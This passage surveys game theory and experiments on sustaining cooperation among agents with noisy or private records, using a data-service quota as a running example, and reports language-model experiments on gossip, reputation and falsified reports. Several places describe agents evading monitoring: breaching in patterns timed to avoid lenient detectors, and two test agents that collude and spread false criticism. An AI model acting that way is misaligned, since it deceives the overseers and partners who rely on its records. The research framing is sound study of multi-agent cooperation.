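The simplest rule is to treat any visible departure from the agreed policy as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested this in a game called Coins. Two players collect coins on a small board. A player gets one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Two agents that always cooperated scored 68 each. Two agents that punished any departure from their learned cooperative policy scored 2, the same as two agents that always defected. They scored so low because they had been trained separately and had learned slightly different ways to cooperate, so each treated the other's cooperation as defection.

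Lerer and Peysakhovich got a score of 63 by judging actions by their value. Their agent simulates the game with the partner's actual action and with the expected one, and keeps a running total of how much the partner gained by deviating. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained. A partner that takes a different route to the same coin gains nothing, so the total doesn't change.

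An agent that can't see its partner's actions can still watch its own payoffs. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested this in a game where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Each agent cooperates while its total catch stays above a threshold, set using simulated games with cooperative and selfish partners. With a higher threshold, an agent detects defectors sooner but punishes cooperative partners more often. The method worked in the fishing game and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2.

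Watching payoffs failed when the harm became rare. In a second version of Pong, when one player scored, the other had a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the average harm was the same. A partner of the agent that watched its payoffs did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by defecting in the first version, but 5.7 points worse in the second. The agent that estimated the gain from each action gave its partner almost the same reason to cooperate in both versions. Customers of the data service who watch only their own waiting times could therefore detect constant overuse, but would be slow to notice a breach that rarely causes an outage.

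A classifier can learn to detect defection from examples instead of applying an explicit rule. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained cooperative and selfish policies, then used recordings of their play to train a neural network that estimates how cooperative a partner is. The network receives only the sequence of game states, without the partner's actions or rewards. An agent using this estimate responds with a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it detects. In two simple games, it avoided exploitation while cooperating with willing partners. The classifier has no built-in limit on false alarms like the one from Ville's inequality, so its error rates must be measured separately. It could also miss kinds of defection that were absent from its training examples, as could detectors of secret coordination.

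### Honest mistakes and disputed terms

A test can show that an agent departed from the agreed probabilities, but not why. Suppose an agent tries to claim half of the slots, but a flaw in its random number generator makes it claim 55%. Capitaine and colleagues' running test would eventually flag it as a defector, though only after about 600 rounds or more on average. To make punishing such an error unlikely, the agents could agree to tolerate any rate up to 55%. In the test designed to detect an agent that claims 80%, each claim would then multiply the evidence of defection by 0.8/0.55, or 1.45, and each slot left unclaimed would multiply it by 0.2/0.45, or 0.44. The chance of flagging an agent within the tolerance stays at 5% or less, while the time needed to catch one that claims 80% rises only from about 16 rounds to 22.

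Bursts of work cause a different problem, because the running test treats every round as independent. An agent that needs the slot all morning and never in the afternoon claims it half the time, but the test judges it a defector after its first eight claims. If the agents want to allow this pattern, they should agree on a daily total and count claims over the whole day.

An agent can make a reasonable choice that turns out badly. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an unfair split. A partner who looks only at the result will blame someone who chose the fair die and was unlucky, and people in the experiment did rely heavily on the result. Similarly, an agent that asks the data service for yesterday's sales may expect ten rows and get ten thousand. The request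 looks oversized in a log of effects but ordinary in a log of arguments. An overseer needs both logs, because an agent judged only by its arguments could repeatedly make requests that tend to turn out large.

Agents can also agree on every fact in the log and still disagree about whether one of them defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any agent's way of cooperating is compatible with any other's. They note that without this assumption, the agents must also agree on which way to cooperate and how to split the gains. Agents can disagree even about a simple quota. Suppose an agent with a limit of 100 requests per day sends 100 just before midnight by its own clock and 100 more just after. It has kept to the limit by that clock, but by the clock of a service in another time zone, it sent 200 requests in one day.

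More data can't settle whether an agent defected when each agent is testing the log against a different rule. The agents need to record the clock, the tolerance, the test and its threshold, along with the quota, before play begins. Otherwise, an agent that punishes what it sees as a breach will look to the other as if it broke the agreement.

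## When each agent has only its own record

Two agents that have agreed on a quota, a test and a threshold can still come into conflict if they apply the test to different logs. Suppose the data service stops publishing usage reports. Each of its two customers now keeps its own log of how fast its requests come back, and after every round its agent records the other agent's conduct there as "clean" or "breach". One entry in ten is wrong, so q = 0.9 and p = 0.1. The two logs err independently, and neither firm can read the other's. As before, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its own entry, so the agent learns nothing more from its payoff.

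### Why grim trigger fails

Suppose both agents use grim trigger and each is certain that the other does too. In round one both keep to the quota, but the first agent's log shows a breach. Because grim trigger starts with cooperation, the first agent must conclude that the entry is an error. It also knows that the second agent's log is clean with probability 0.9, and that if it is, the second agent will keep to the quota in round two.

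Grim trigger now requires the first agent to exceed the quota permanently. At δ = 0.9, that would give it an average of about 1.40 from then on, because the second agent would soon notice and retaliate. If it ignores the entry, it can expect about 1.74, so it does better not to punish. The second agent can work this out before round one. The threat of punishment therefore doesn't deter it, because the first agent will attribute the entry to error and the second can earn 2 from the breach without being punished.

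If the agents shared a record, both would see the false entry. Each would expect the other to punish, so exceeding the quota would be its best reply. Private logs remove that expectation, and a different fixed rule doesn't restore it. *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 2000) recounts Hitoshi Matsushima's 1991 result that, if private signals are independent, an equilibrium in which nobody randomises must in general repeat an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the quota game, this means both agents would exceed the quota in every round.

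Agents that follow a rule without checking whether it is worth following have a different problem. Suppose two agents both play tit-for-tat and the first misreads the other's move in round one.

| Round | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps to the quota, but logs a false breach | Keeps to the quota |
| 2 | Exceeds it | Keeps to it |
| 3 | Keeps to it | Exceeds it |
| 4 | Exceeds it | Keeps to it |

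The agents take turns retaliating until one of them misreads another entry. That second error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to lead both agents to exceed the quota. Over a long run, both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both exceed the quota in another quarter, and they alternate in the remaining half, for an average payoff of 2.25. Rarer errors delay the decline to this average but don't prevent it.

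### Starting with some doubt

Grim trigger failed because the first agent was certain that the second had cooperated. Sekiguchi's *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (1997) removed that certainty by having each player choose at random, before the first round, whether to play grim trigger or defect throughout. A bad signal may then mean that the other player has defected from the start. Sekiguchi proved that patient players can achieve nearly full cooperation this way if signal errors are small. His proof covered only some prisoner's dilemmas, but Bhaskar and Obara extended it to all of them in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (2000).

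Their formulas show how an agent's beliefs would change in the quota game. At δ = 0.65 and with one entry in ten wrong, each agent has to start with grim trigger with probability 0.76. The same number is the agent's threshold for cooperating, so it prefers to keep to the quota if it thinks the other is more than 76% likely to still be cooperating, and to exceed the quota if it thinks this is less likely.

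| What the agent's log shows | Chance that the other agent is still cooperating |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 76% |
| One clean entry | 87% |
| A long run of clean entries | about 89% |
| A breach entry in round one | 23% |
| A breach entry after a long clean run | 42% |

In the last row, the chance that the other agent is still cooperating is below half, even though a long clean run should rule out a partner that defected from the start. The breach entry has two equally likely explanations, each involving one error: the agent misread this round, or the other agent misread the round before and began to punish. A few less likely histories, in which the other agent stopped cooperating earlier, bring the chance below half. The agent therefore has good reason to punish now, and it does.

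This arrangement gives each agent an average payoff of about 2.13, but more patient agents can't use it directly. At δ = 0.9, an agent prefers to keep cooperating whenever it puts the chance that the other is still cooperating above 22%. A breach entry after two clean ones leaves that chance at 34%, so the agent would not punish. The agents can solve this by splitting the rounds into four separate games, as with late entries, which lowers the discount factor in each to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and gives an average of about 2.08. The accuracy of the records matters more than patience here. If only one entry in a hundred were wrong, the average could reach about 2.9, provided the agents also had a shared random draw that occasionally restarted the game.

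### Logs that err together

Suppose instead that most false entries have a common cause, such as a network fault that slows both firms' requests. An agent that sees a breach entry can then infer that the other agent probably has one too and is about to punish, so the two records together are close to a public one. George Mailath and Stephen Morris studied such nearly public signals in 2002. Bhaskar and Obara credit them with showing that trigger strategies can again give each player a definite reason to punish, without randomising.

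More patient agents need more overlap between their errors, because they require less confidence before they overlook a breach entry. Under Bhaskar and Obara's condition, two agents with δ = 0.9 and logs that are each wrong one time in ten can use plain grim trigger only if about 84% of one agent's false entries also appear in the other's log. Their average payoff is then about 2, roughly what grim trigger achieved with a shared record.

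### Making the other agent indifferent

An agent doesn't need to work out what the other agent believes if its best action is the same whatever the other has seen. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki built a strategy on this idea in 2002. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a two-state variant of tit-for-tat. In the cooperative state, an agent keeps to the quota, and after a breach entry it moves to the punishing state with some probability r. In the punishing state, it exceeds the quota, and after a clean entry it moves back with some probability s.

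The two probabilities are set so that the other agent is always exactly indifferent between keeping to the quota and exceeding it. Let V be what the other agent can expect on average when it faces an agent in the cooperative state, and W what it can expect when it faces one in the punishing state. A breach against a cooperative agent gains g now and raises the chance of a breach entry from p to q. The gain and the expected loss balance when

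**(1 − δ)g = δ(q − p)r(V − W).**

Against a punishing agent, keeping to the quota lowers an agent's payoff now from 1 to 0 but makes a return to cooperation more likely, so a second equation must also hold, with 1 in place of g and s in place of r. In the quota game at δ = 0.9, V is 2.75 and W is 1.125, which gives r ≈ 0.17 and s ≈ 0.085, so an agent overlooks about five out of six breach entries.

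Since each agent is indifferent after every history, it is willing to randomise in the way that keeps the other indifferent. This is true whatever it believes about the other's log, so theorists call such equilibria belief-free. Under Iwasaki and colleagues' condition, the strategy works in the quota game at any δ above about 0.61. The starting average of 2.75 equals the best that two agents could get if they shared a clean-or-breach entry of the same accuracy and treated each other alike.

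That average is discounted, however, so it hides a slow decline in cooperation. Two cooperating agents keep cooperating for about 30 rounds, but once both are punishing, it takes about 59 rounds on average before either stops. If the relationship goes on indefinitely, both end up exceeding the quota in nearly three rounds out of four. A higher δ doesn't help, because r and s both shrink as δ rises and their ratio stays the same. If δ = 0.9 means each round has a one in ten chance of being the last, few pairs last long enough to reach that point. Longer-lived pairs would need a shared random draw that sometimes returns both agents to the cooperative state.

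### Exchanging reports and reviewing long stretches

Two agents that can talk would have a public record if both honestly reported what they logged after every round. But an agent that has just logged a breach would often rather keep quiet, because reporting it would start a punishment that hurts it too.

In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima published folk theorems for players who observe privately but can send public messages. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite write in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2024) that, under Kandori and Matsushima's conditions, each player's future payoff can be independent of its own message. With three customers, the third one's reports could determine how the first two are treated but not its own treatment, so it would have no reason to lie. Naghizadeh and Liu apply the theorem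 to their firms that share security information. Without an outside monitor, the firms can still cooperate if they have a platform for exchanging their private views of one another's honesty.

This approach relies on the signals of players outside the pair whose conduct is in question, so it cannot be used when there are only two agents. It also gives those outside players no reason to prefer a true report to a false one, so a small favour from another player could persuade them to lie. McLean and colleagues therefore look for equilibria in which any departure that affects the outcome, whether in an action or in a message, lowers the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. They give conditions, based on the messages of all players together, under which a folk theorem still holds.

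Takuo Sugaya's general folk theorem, published in 2022, doesn't require agents to exchange messages. Agents group rounds into long review phases and respond to a count of signals instead of to each one. Over 100 rounds, an agent that keeps to the quota leaves about 10 breach entries in the other's log, give or take 3, while one that breaches in 10 rounds leaves about 18. The counts are much more reliable than single entries, but the response comes late. Even with an exact record, a delay of 99 rounds required a δ of 0.993. If errors in the two logs are correlated, an agent may also be able to estimate the other's count from its own entries, and stop keeping to the quota once it expects to pass the review. Iwasaki and colleagues describe the strategies in a general folk theorem for private monitoring as excessively complicated and note that they require nearly complete patience.

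### What two software agents could run

The two-state strategy is the easiest to program. It needs one stored bit, the latest log entry and a random number, which a language-model agent should get from a program rather than make up. The firms must also know the error rates and payoffs, and the strategy is sensitive to small changes in them. If a breach were worth 2.2 instead of 2, the other agent would breach whenever it faced a cooperative partner. A firm could allow a margin by setting r at 0.2, but its own agent would then get a lower payoff from punishing than from overlooking the entry. An agent that reconsiders its choice every round would therefore stop punishing, while a fixed program would continue unless its operator intervened.

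Sekiguchi's construction is more robust to such uncertainty. Bhaskar and Obara report that equilibria of this kind survive when each player has a little private information about its own payoffs, and they suspect that belief-free equilibria are less likely to survive. But to use it, an operator would have to deploy, with a known probability, an agent that defects from the first round onwards, and few firms would sign a contract on those terms.

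Two real firms would probably do better to change how they get their records. They could take their entries from the same meter, which would make most errors common to both, or ask the service to publish its figures again. Comparing their logs after a dispute would also help, if both logs can be trusted. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members similarly worked hard to make their sales known to one another and used sales between firms to transfer profits.

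### How people cope with private signals

People cooperate under private monitoring more readily than theory suggests. Aoyagi and colleagues compared the three kinds of monitoring by having 206 subjects at New York University play repeated games with a one in ten chance of ending after every round. Each subject played under only one kind of monitoring and saw the full history of actions and signals after each repeated game. Players earned 42.2 points each when both cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator earned 8 points more, and mutual defection earned each player 22.4 points less. With perfect monitoring, cooperation would have required a chance of continuing (δ) of only about 0.26, far below the actual 0.9.

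The table gives the rates from their 2015 working paper. The first two rows cover the last four repeated games of each session, and the last three rows are estimates of how many subjects used each strategy.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
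| Cooperated after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Used grim trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Used tit-for-tat | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Kept a running tally | 0% | 11% | 20% |

Over all rounds, cooperation under private monitoring did not differ significantly from cooperation under either of the other two kinds of monitoring. But grim trigger almost disappeared under private monitoring. In the most common cooperative strategy, a player keeps a running tally between −2 and 2, adding one after a good signal and subtracting one after a bad one, and cooperates while the tally is zero or higher. After two good signals, it takes three bad ones in a row to start a punishment. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude in the published 2019 version that such changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on efficiency.

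The subjects do not seem to have been playing the simplest belief-free equilibrium. In that equilibrium, keeping the other player indifferent requires a weaker reaction to the latest signal under perfect monitoring than under noisy monitoring. Overall, the subjects reacted most strongly when monitoring was perfect, although the order reversed in second-round choices alone. Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama's 2013 experiment on private monitoring had also found that people responded more to a signal when it was more accurate.

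Leniency also appears when the noise is in the actions themselves. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied a game in which a player's choice was sometimes switched to the opposite action. Both players saw what had happened but not what the other had intended. According to Aoyagi and colleagues' summary, noise did not clearly change the level of cooperation, but it made strategies more lenient and forgiving. Players looked back over several rounds instead of reacting only to the last.

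Later experiments suggest when a better record increases cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave subjects private signals whose correlation depended on the players' actions, which in theory can help sustain cooperation. Many subjects took the correlation into account, but they cooperated no more than a control group with independent signals, because that group was more lenient. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compared several sets of payoffs and found that public signals led to more cooperation than private ones only when cooperating was costly and brought too little benefit. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, cooperating gave the other player 3.8 times what it cost. In the quota game, a breach gains as much as a round of punishment takes away, which makes it far more tempting than in that experiment, so a shared record might matter more.

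Leniency can be exploited. If an agent punishes only after two breach entries in a row, a partner that breaches every second round has a 9% chance of triggering punishment in any two rounds, the same as when entries are released in pairs. The lenient people in these experiments played against other people, about a quarter of whom defected throughout under private monitoring. None faced software that could search for the most profitable pattern of breaches.

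An experimenter could use the same method to measure whether a language-model agent is lenient enough to cooperate, or too lenient to deter such a search. The experimenter would keep the payoffs fixed, vary only who sees which signal, and record how often the agent cooperates after it has cooperated and received a bad signal. The results could be compared with the human rates of 41%, 55% and 47%. The test would need to be repeated with different wordings of the instructions, since a prompt that stresses the error rate may produce the leniency by itself. Pairing an agent only with copies of itself would be misleading, because two copies are likely to treat a doubtful entry alike, whereas agents from different firms may not.

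## Reputation and reports among agents that rarely meet again

When two agents interact repeatedly, either can punish the other for a breach. On a large platform, two agents may never meet again. Suppose the data service has thousands of customers, and an agent that has run out of requests can ask another agent, picked at random by the service, to lend it some. Lending lowers the lender's payoff by 1 and raises the borrower's by 3. If the lender refuses, the borrower cannot retaliate, so other agents would have to punish the lender.

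Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others. Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a version in which every agent alternates between the two roles and has a new partner each round. Suppose that everyone sees every action, and that everyone stops helping for good after the first refusal. A donor that helps can then expect

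−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²),

while a donor that refuses gets 0 from then on. Helping is at least as good when

**δ ≥ c/b,**

which is 1/3 in the lending example. (Zhu and colleagues write γ for the discount factor.) This is the earlier threshold g/(g + ℓ) in another form. If two agents helped each other in the same round, refusing would save c, and losing the arrangement would cost b − c per round. A public record can therefore replace repeated meetings with the same partner.

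### Why it matters whom an agent refused

Ending all cooperation after one refusal punishes thousands of agents for the conduct of one. It would be better to refuse only agents that have refused others. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule of this kind, called image scoring, in 1998. Under this rule, as described in *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017), an agent looks at its partner's last few actions and defects if at least a certain number were defections.

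A weakness of image scoring is that an agent damages its own record when it punishes another agent for refusing to lend. Suppose an agent with a clean record meets a borrower that has often refused to lend. If the agent refuses, it saves 1, but the next potential lender may see that refusal and turn it down, in which case it loses 3. The agent does better to lend, and if every agent reasons this way, nobody punishes the borrower for its refusals.

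An agent that punishes a defector by refusing to cooperate needs a record that distinguishes this refusal from an ordinary one. In models by Robert Sugden (1986) and Kandori (1992), each agent carries a label, "good" or "bad", and everyone starts with a good one. A label turns bad only if the agent defects against a partner whose label is good, so agents can refuse to cooperate with bad partners without harming their own reputation. The label is a single bit, but whoever assigns it has to know what the agent did and which label its partner had at the time, which depends on the partner's earlier conduct.

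Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that researchers disagree about how much of each other's history agents should see. In theory, seeing more helps agents identify second-order free riders, which always help others and so avoid the losses that come with punishing anyone. But experiments suggest that people mostly judge others by their actions alone.

### What strangers have to see

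Heller and Mohlin model a very large population in which nobody maintains labels. Agents meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each agent sees a small random sample of what its partner did against others, and it bases its choice only on this sample. The agents are very patient. A few of them stick to some fixed behaviour whether or not it benefits them.

In the quota game, this information isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Exceeding the quota gains an agent 2 if its partner keeps to it, but only 1 if its partner exceeds it too. A partner that exceeded the quota several times in the sample is more likely to do so again, so agents are most tempted to exceed it against a partner with a clean record, which is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires. An agent that always exceeds the quota outperforms the rest, and under a mild condition on the fixed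 behaviours, universal defection is the only stable outcome however many past actions the agents see.

If defecting gained an agent less against a cooperator than against another defector, seeing two of a partner's past actions would be enough to sustain cooperation. All agents would cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more, but only some would defect after seeing exactly one. If nobody punished a single defection, an agent could defect occasionally at almost no risk, because a partner would rarely see two of its defections in one sample. If everyone punished it, defection would spread, because each defection appears in two later samples on average and would provoke two more defections. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, a sixth of the ordinary agents punish a single defection in equilibrium. When agents see only one past action, cooperation also requires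 that defecting gain less than mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection.

Heller and Mohlin then vary what the sample shows about each past round.

| What an agent sees of at least two past rounds | When strangers can sustain full cooperation | Possible in the quota game? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's action | A breach gains less against a cooperator than against a defector | No |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | A breach gains less than half of what it costs the other side | No |
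| Both sides' actions | A breach gains less than half of what it costs the other side | No |
| The partner's action, but only if the other side cooperated | Always | Yes |

The second row describes a platform that can detect that two parties are in dispute but not who is at fault. In the quota game, an agent gains 2 from a breach and loses 3 from each retaliation, so deterring breaches requires at least 2/3 of a retaliation per breach on average. But the dispute also appears in the record of the agent that suffered the breach, and later partners retaliate against that agent just as often. Since each retaliation is itself a breach, each breach leads to at least 4/3 new breaches on average, and defection spreads through the population.

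Showing both agents' actions doesn't solve the problem. When defection is this tempting, an agent that defected alone was probably an ordinary agent retaliating. If both agents defected, at least one was probably a habitual defector. Agents then have reason to respond more harshly when both defected than when only one did, which discourages the retaliation that cooperation depends on.

Leaving out rounds in which the other side breached removes this difficulty. An agent that exceeds the quota at the same time as its partner does not harm its own record, so it can safely breach against partners that are likely to breach. The last row of the table thus gives agents less information than the row above it, yet works in more games. Kandori's theorem on more informative public signals does not apply here, because each agent draws a private sample. A data service with a complete log could publish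 such samples itself, but it would have to know what both sides did to decide which rounds to leave out.

Even with the best sample, everyone defecting remains an equilibrium. The negative results are somewhat weaker if agents can take their own history or the date into account. Heller and Mohlin then rule out full cooperation in games where defecting is more tempting against a cooperator than against a defector, but they do not rule out every partly cooperative outcome.

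### Replacing the public record with gossip

On many platforms, no one publishes a record of agents' actions, but agents can talk. Zhu and colleagues compare three monitoring structures for the donation game. Under private monitoring, only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. Under perfect public monitoring, everyone sees it. Under what they call imperfect public monitoring via gossip, only the donor and the recipient see it, but the recipient then sends everyone a message about it.

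In one model, gossip can sustain cooperation under the same condition as a perfect public record, δ ≥ c/b, if recipients tell the truth. But recipients have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, because their messages don't affect their own future. McLean and colleagues set out to remove this weakness.

The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof also has the flaw of image scoring. Donors help recipients that nobody has reported for defecting and refuse the others, and every recipient reports what its donor did. If a donor with a clean record refuses a recipient with a bad one, as the strategy requires, the recipient reports the refusal and the donor loses its clean record. When δ is above c/b and most other agents have clean records, the donor does better by helping, a case the proof doesn't cover.

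Agents could avoid the problem by ignoring reports from recipients that have bad records, at least while such recipients are rare. The proposition also holds if everyone stops helping after the first report of a refusal, but a single false report could then end cooperation across the whole population.

### Punishment without any reports

Zhu and colleagues also state that under private monitoring, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round. This seems to contradict an earlier result. According to Heller and Mohlin, Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and a 1994 article by Glenn Ellison showed that a large but finite population can sustain cooperation even if agents know nothing about their partners' past. Every agent starts by cooperating and defects forever once any partner has defected against it. A single defection then spreads through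 the population until other agents defect against the one that started it.

Suppose four agents play the quota game in random pairs, with new pairs every round. The first agent exceeds the quota against the second in round one, and both exceed it from round two. Each round, there is a one in three chance that they meet each other, in which case nothing spreads. Otherwise they meet the other two agents, and everyone exceeds the quota from the next round. The first agent gets 5 in round one and 5 again in the round when it meets one of the other two, but 1 in every other round. The prospect of these payoffs deters it from exceeding the quota in the first place if δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for two agents that always meet each other. The second agent is also willing to exceed the quota against the others, because it would lose more than it gained by holding back to slow the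 spread.

The two results rest on different assumptions about what agents respond to. Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that other agents' strategies depend only on public information, so an agent that is refused may know what happened but doesn't treat other agents differently afterwards. In the models of Kandori and Ellison, an agent's own experience with one partner changes how it later treats others.

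Zhu and colleagues also assume that no pair ever meets twice. The recipient therefore can't punish the donor directly, but it could later refuse a third agent, which could still punish the donor. In an endless game, though, the assumption requires an endless supply of new partners, so defection spreading from one agent would have almost no chance of getting back to it. Their claim is therefore reasonable for an unlimited population of strangers, but it doesn't show that private observation rules out cooperation among, say, the thousand customers of a data service that are repeatedly paired at random.

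Contagion would still be a poor basis for a quota among those thousand customers. The number of infected agents can at most double each round, so an infection needs at least ten rounds to reach everyone, and agents must be more patient to be deterred than in a group of four. Cooperation is also fragile. Ellison pointed out that if even one "crazy" agent sometimes defects for no reason, the others should expect an infection to have started already, even if nobody has defected against them for a long time. They then have little reason to keep cooperating. Every large platform probably has at least one such agent, if only because of a software fault.

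### Language-model agents that gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip among language-model agents, using a framework called ALIGN. Each agent has one component that chooses actions and another that writes messages about what it has witnessed. The witness picks one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and its message goes into a log that all agents can read. The prompts tell agents to maximise their own discounted reward, with a discount factor δ of 0.99. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped when the agents believed the game would never end.

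| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Cooperation rose in all eight models, although universal defection remains an equilibrium when agents can gossip. The lower figures are imprecise averages over five runs, with standard errors of 0.16 for Kimi-K2 and 0.24 for Qwen3-235B. The reported scores also imply that each agent acted as donor only four times per run, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reputations hold up over a long period.

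The prompts may account for part of the rise. With gossip on, donors read that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to all future agents, and that others might act on past messages. Without gossip, they read that nobody else would learn what they did. But these hints alone can't explain the results. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as backward induction predicts, while some chat models kept helping. The reasoning models were also more sensitive to δ, helping less when future rewards counted for less.

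Gossip still worked against some forms of exploitation. An agent that always defected and never sent messages received less and less help as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned higher average payoffs than these two because they compared the messages with their own experience.

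When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply if the agents had no shared convention about which digit stood for good. Even with a convention, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. In the theory, one bit about each action is enough because everyone is assumed to know what it means. A platform that publishes a clean-or-breach entry to agents from many different developers can't assume this, so it should state the meaning of each entry in the record itself.

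### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval compares reputation with other mechanisms for making cooperation worthwhile. Six language models play four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. Each model is prompted to maximise its own points. Every combination of models, games and mechanisms runs three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated versions, another round follows with probability 0.8, and agents see the last three rounds of the relevant history. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

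| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | A single round | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same agents keep meeting | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | New partners each round, whose recent rounds are visible | 0.321 |
| Reputation, deeper history | The histories of the partner's past partners are visible as well, and so on | 0.227 |
| Mediation | Agents may let a third party choose for them, under a published plan | 0.695 |
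| Contracts | Agents agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the deeper form of reputation. For the simpler form, they prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker result. Yet the models scored lower with the deeper form than with the simpler one. The difference is smaller than the margins of error, so the deeper history may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds of their partners' histories, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

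Other results suggest that the models didn't use reputation as the theory predicts. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, which is harsh but can discourage defection. However, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. An agent would therefore do better to start again under a new name, which operators can often get easily. Cooperation under reputation also rose when further rounds became less likely, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with gossip.

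In the models' written reasoning, uncertainty about other agents' intentions came up in 58% of cases under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism. Mediation and contracts leave less to interpret. For example, if a contract makes an agent pay 3 to its partner whenever it exceeds the quota, the agent doesn't have to predict how strangers will read its record. One party must still observe the breach and collect the payment, but under reputation every future partner has to monitor the agent's behavior.

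Tewolde, the lead researcher, warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that CoopEval compares specific implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Agents proposed and then voted on mediators and contracts themselves, which may explain some of the success of both. The reputation variants showed agents one another's histories but gave them no way to agree on how to judge those histories. This fits with the drop that Zhu and colleagues saw when agents had no shared convention. CoopEval's reputation variants would be worth testing again with a published rule, such as the good and bad labels.

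The ranking also depends on the population of models. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, scored worst under most mechanisms and lowered the averages. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, scores reached 0.99 or more under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.021 without a mechanism. They could not run this simulation for reputation, so it is unknown whether reputation would match the other three mechanisms.

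### When the reports are false

Gossip and published histories depend on most reports being accurate. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied groups of language-model agents in which some reports gave the opposite of an agent's actual choice. The agents played a stag hunt, which lacks the temptation to defect found in the prisoner's dilemma. In the main setting, five agents each choose "stag" or "hare". Hare always pays 2. Stag pays 4 if at least three agents choose it and 0 otherwise, so an agent that expects at least two others to choose stag has reason to choose it too.

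The agents choose one after another and see the earlier choices in a public transcript. In each run, the experimenters' program picks some agents at random and reverses their choices before anyone else sees them. It also writes a new justification to match each reversed choice. The other agents don't know this is happening.

| Share of agents whose choices were reversed | Groups that would have succeeded by original choices | Groups that succeeded after the reversals |
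|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

The middle column shows that the agents' own choices changed much less than the last column might suggest. The program reversed the agents' actions as well as the reports, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of false reports on willingness to cooperate. When four of five agents choose stag and the program turns their choices into hare, the hunt fails whatever anyone believes.

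Those choices did follow the transcript to some extent. Honest agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when the transcript reported only stag choices than when it reported none. Liu and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Measuring the effect of false reports alone would require reversing the report while leaving the action unchanged. The experiment also had no comparison group of five agents without reversals.

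The experiment suggests that the agents were too slow to stop trusting a bad record. With 80% of agents reversed, honest agents averaged 1.44 per turn, although always choosing hare would have guaranteed them 2. The agents had little time to learn, since games lasted at most four rounds. A data service's customers would have a similar problem if someone tampered with the usage figures. They would need an independent check, such as their own response times, to notice the tampering.

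### One witness per game

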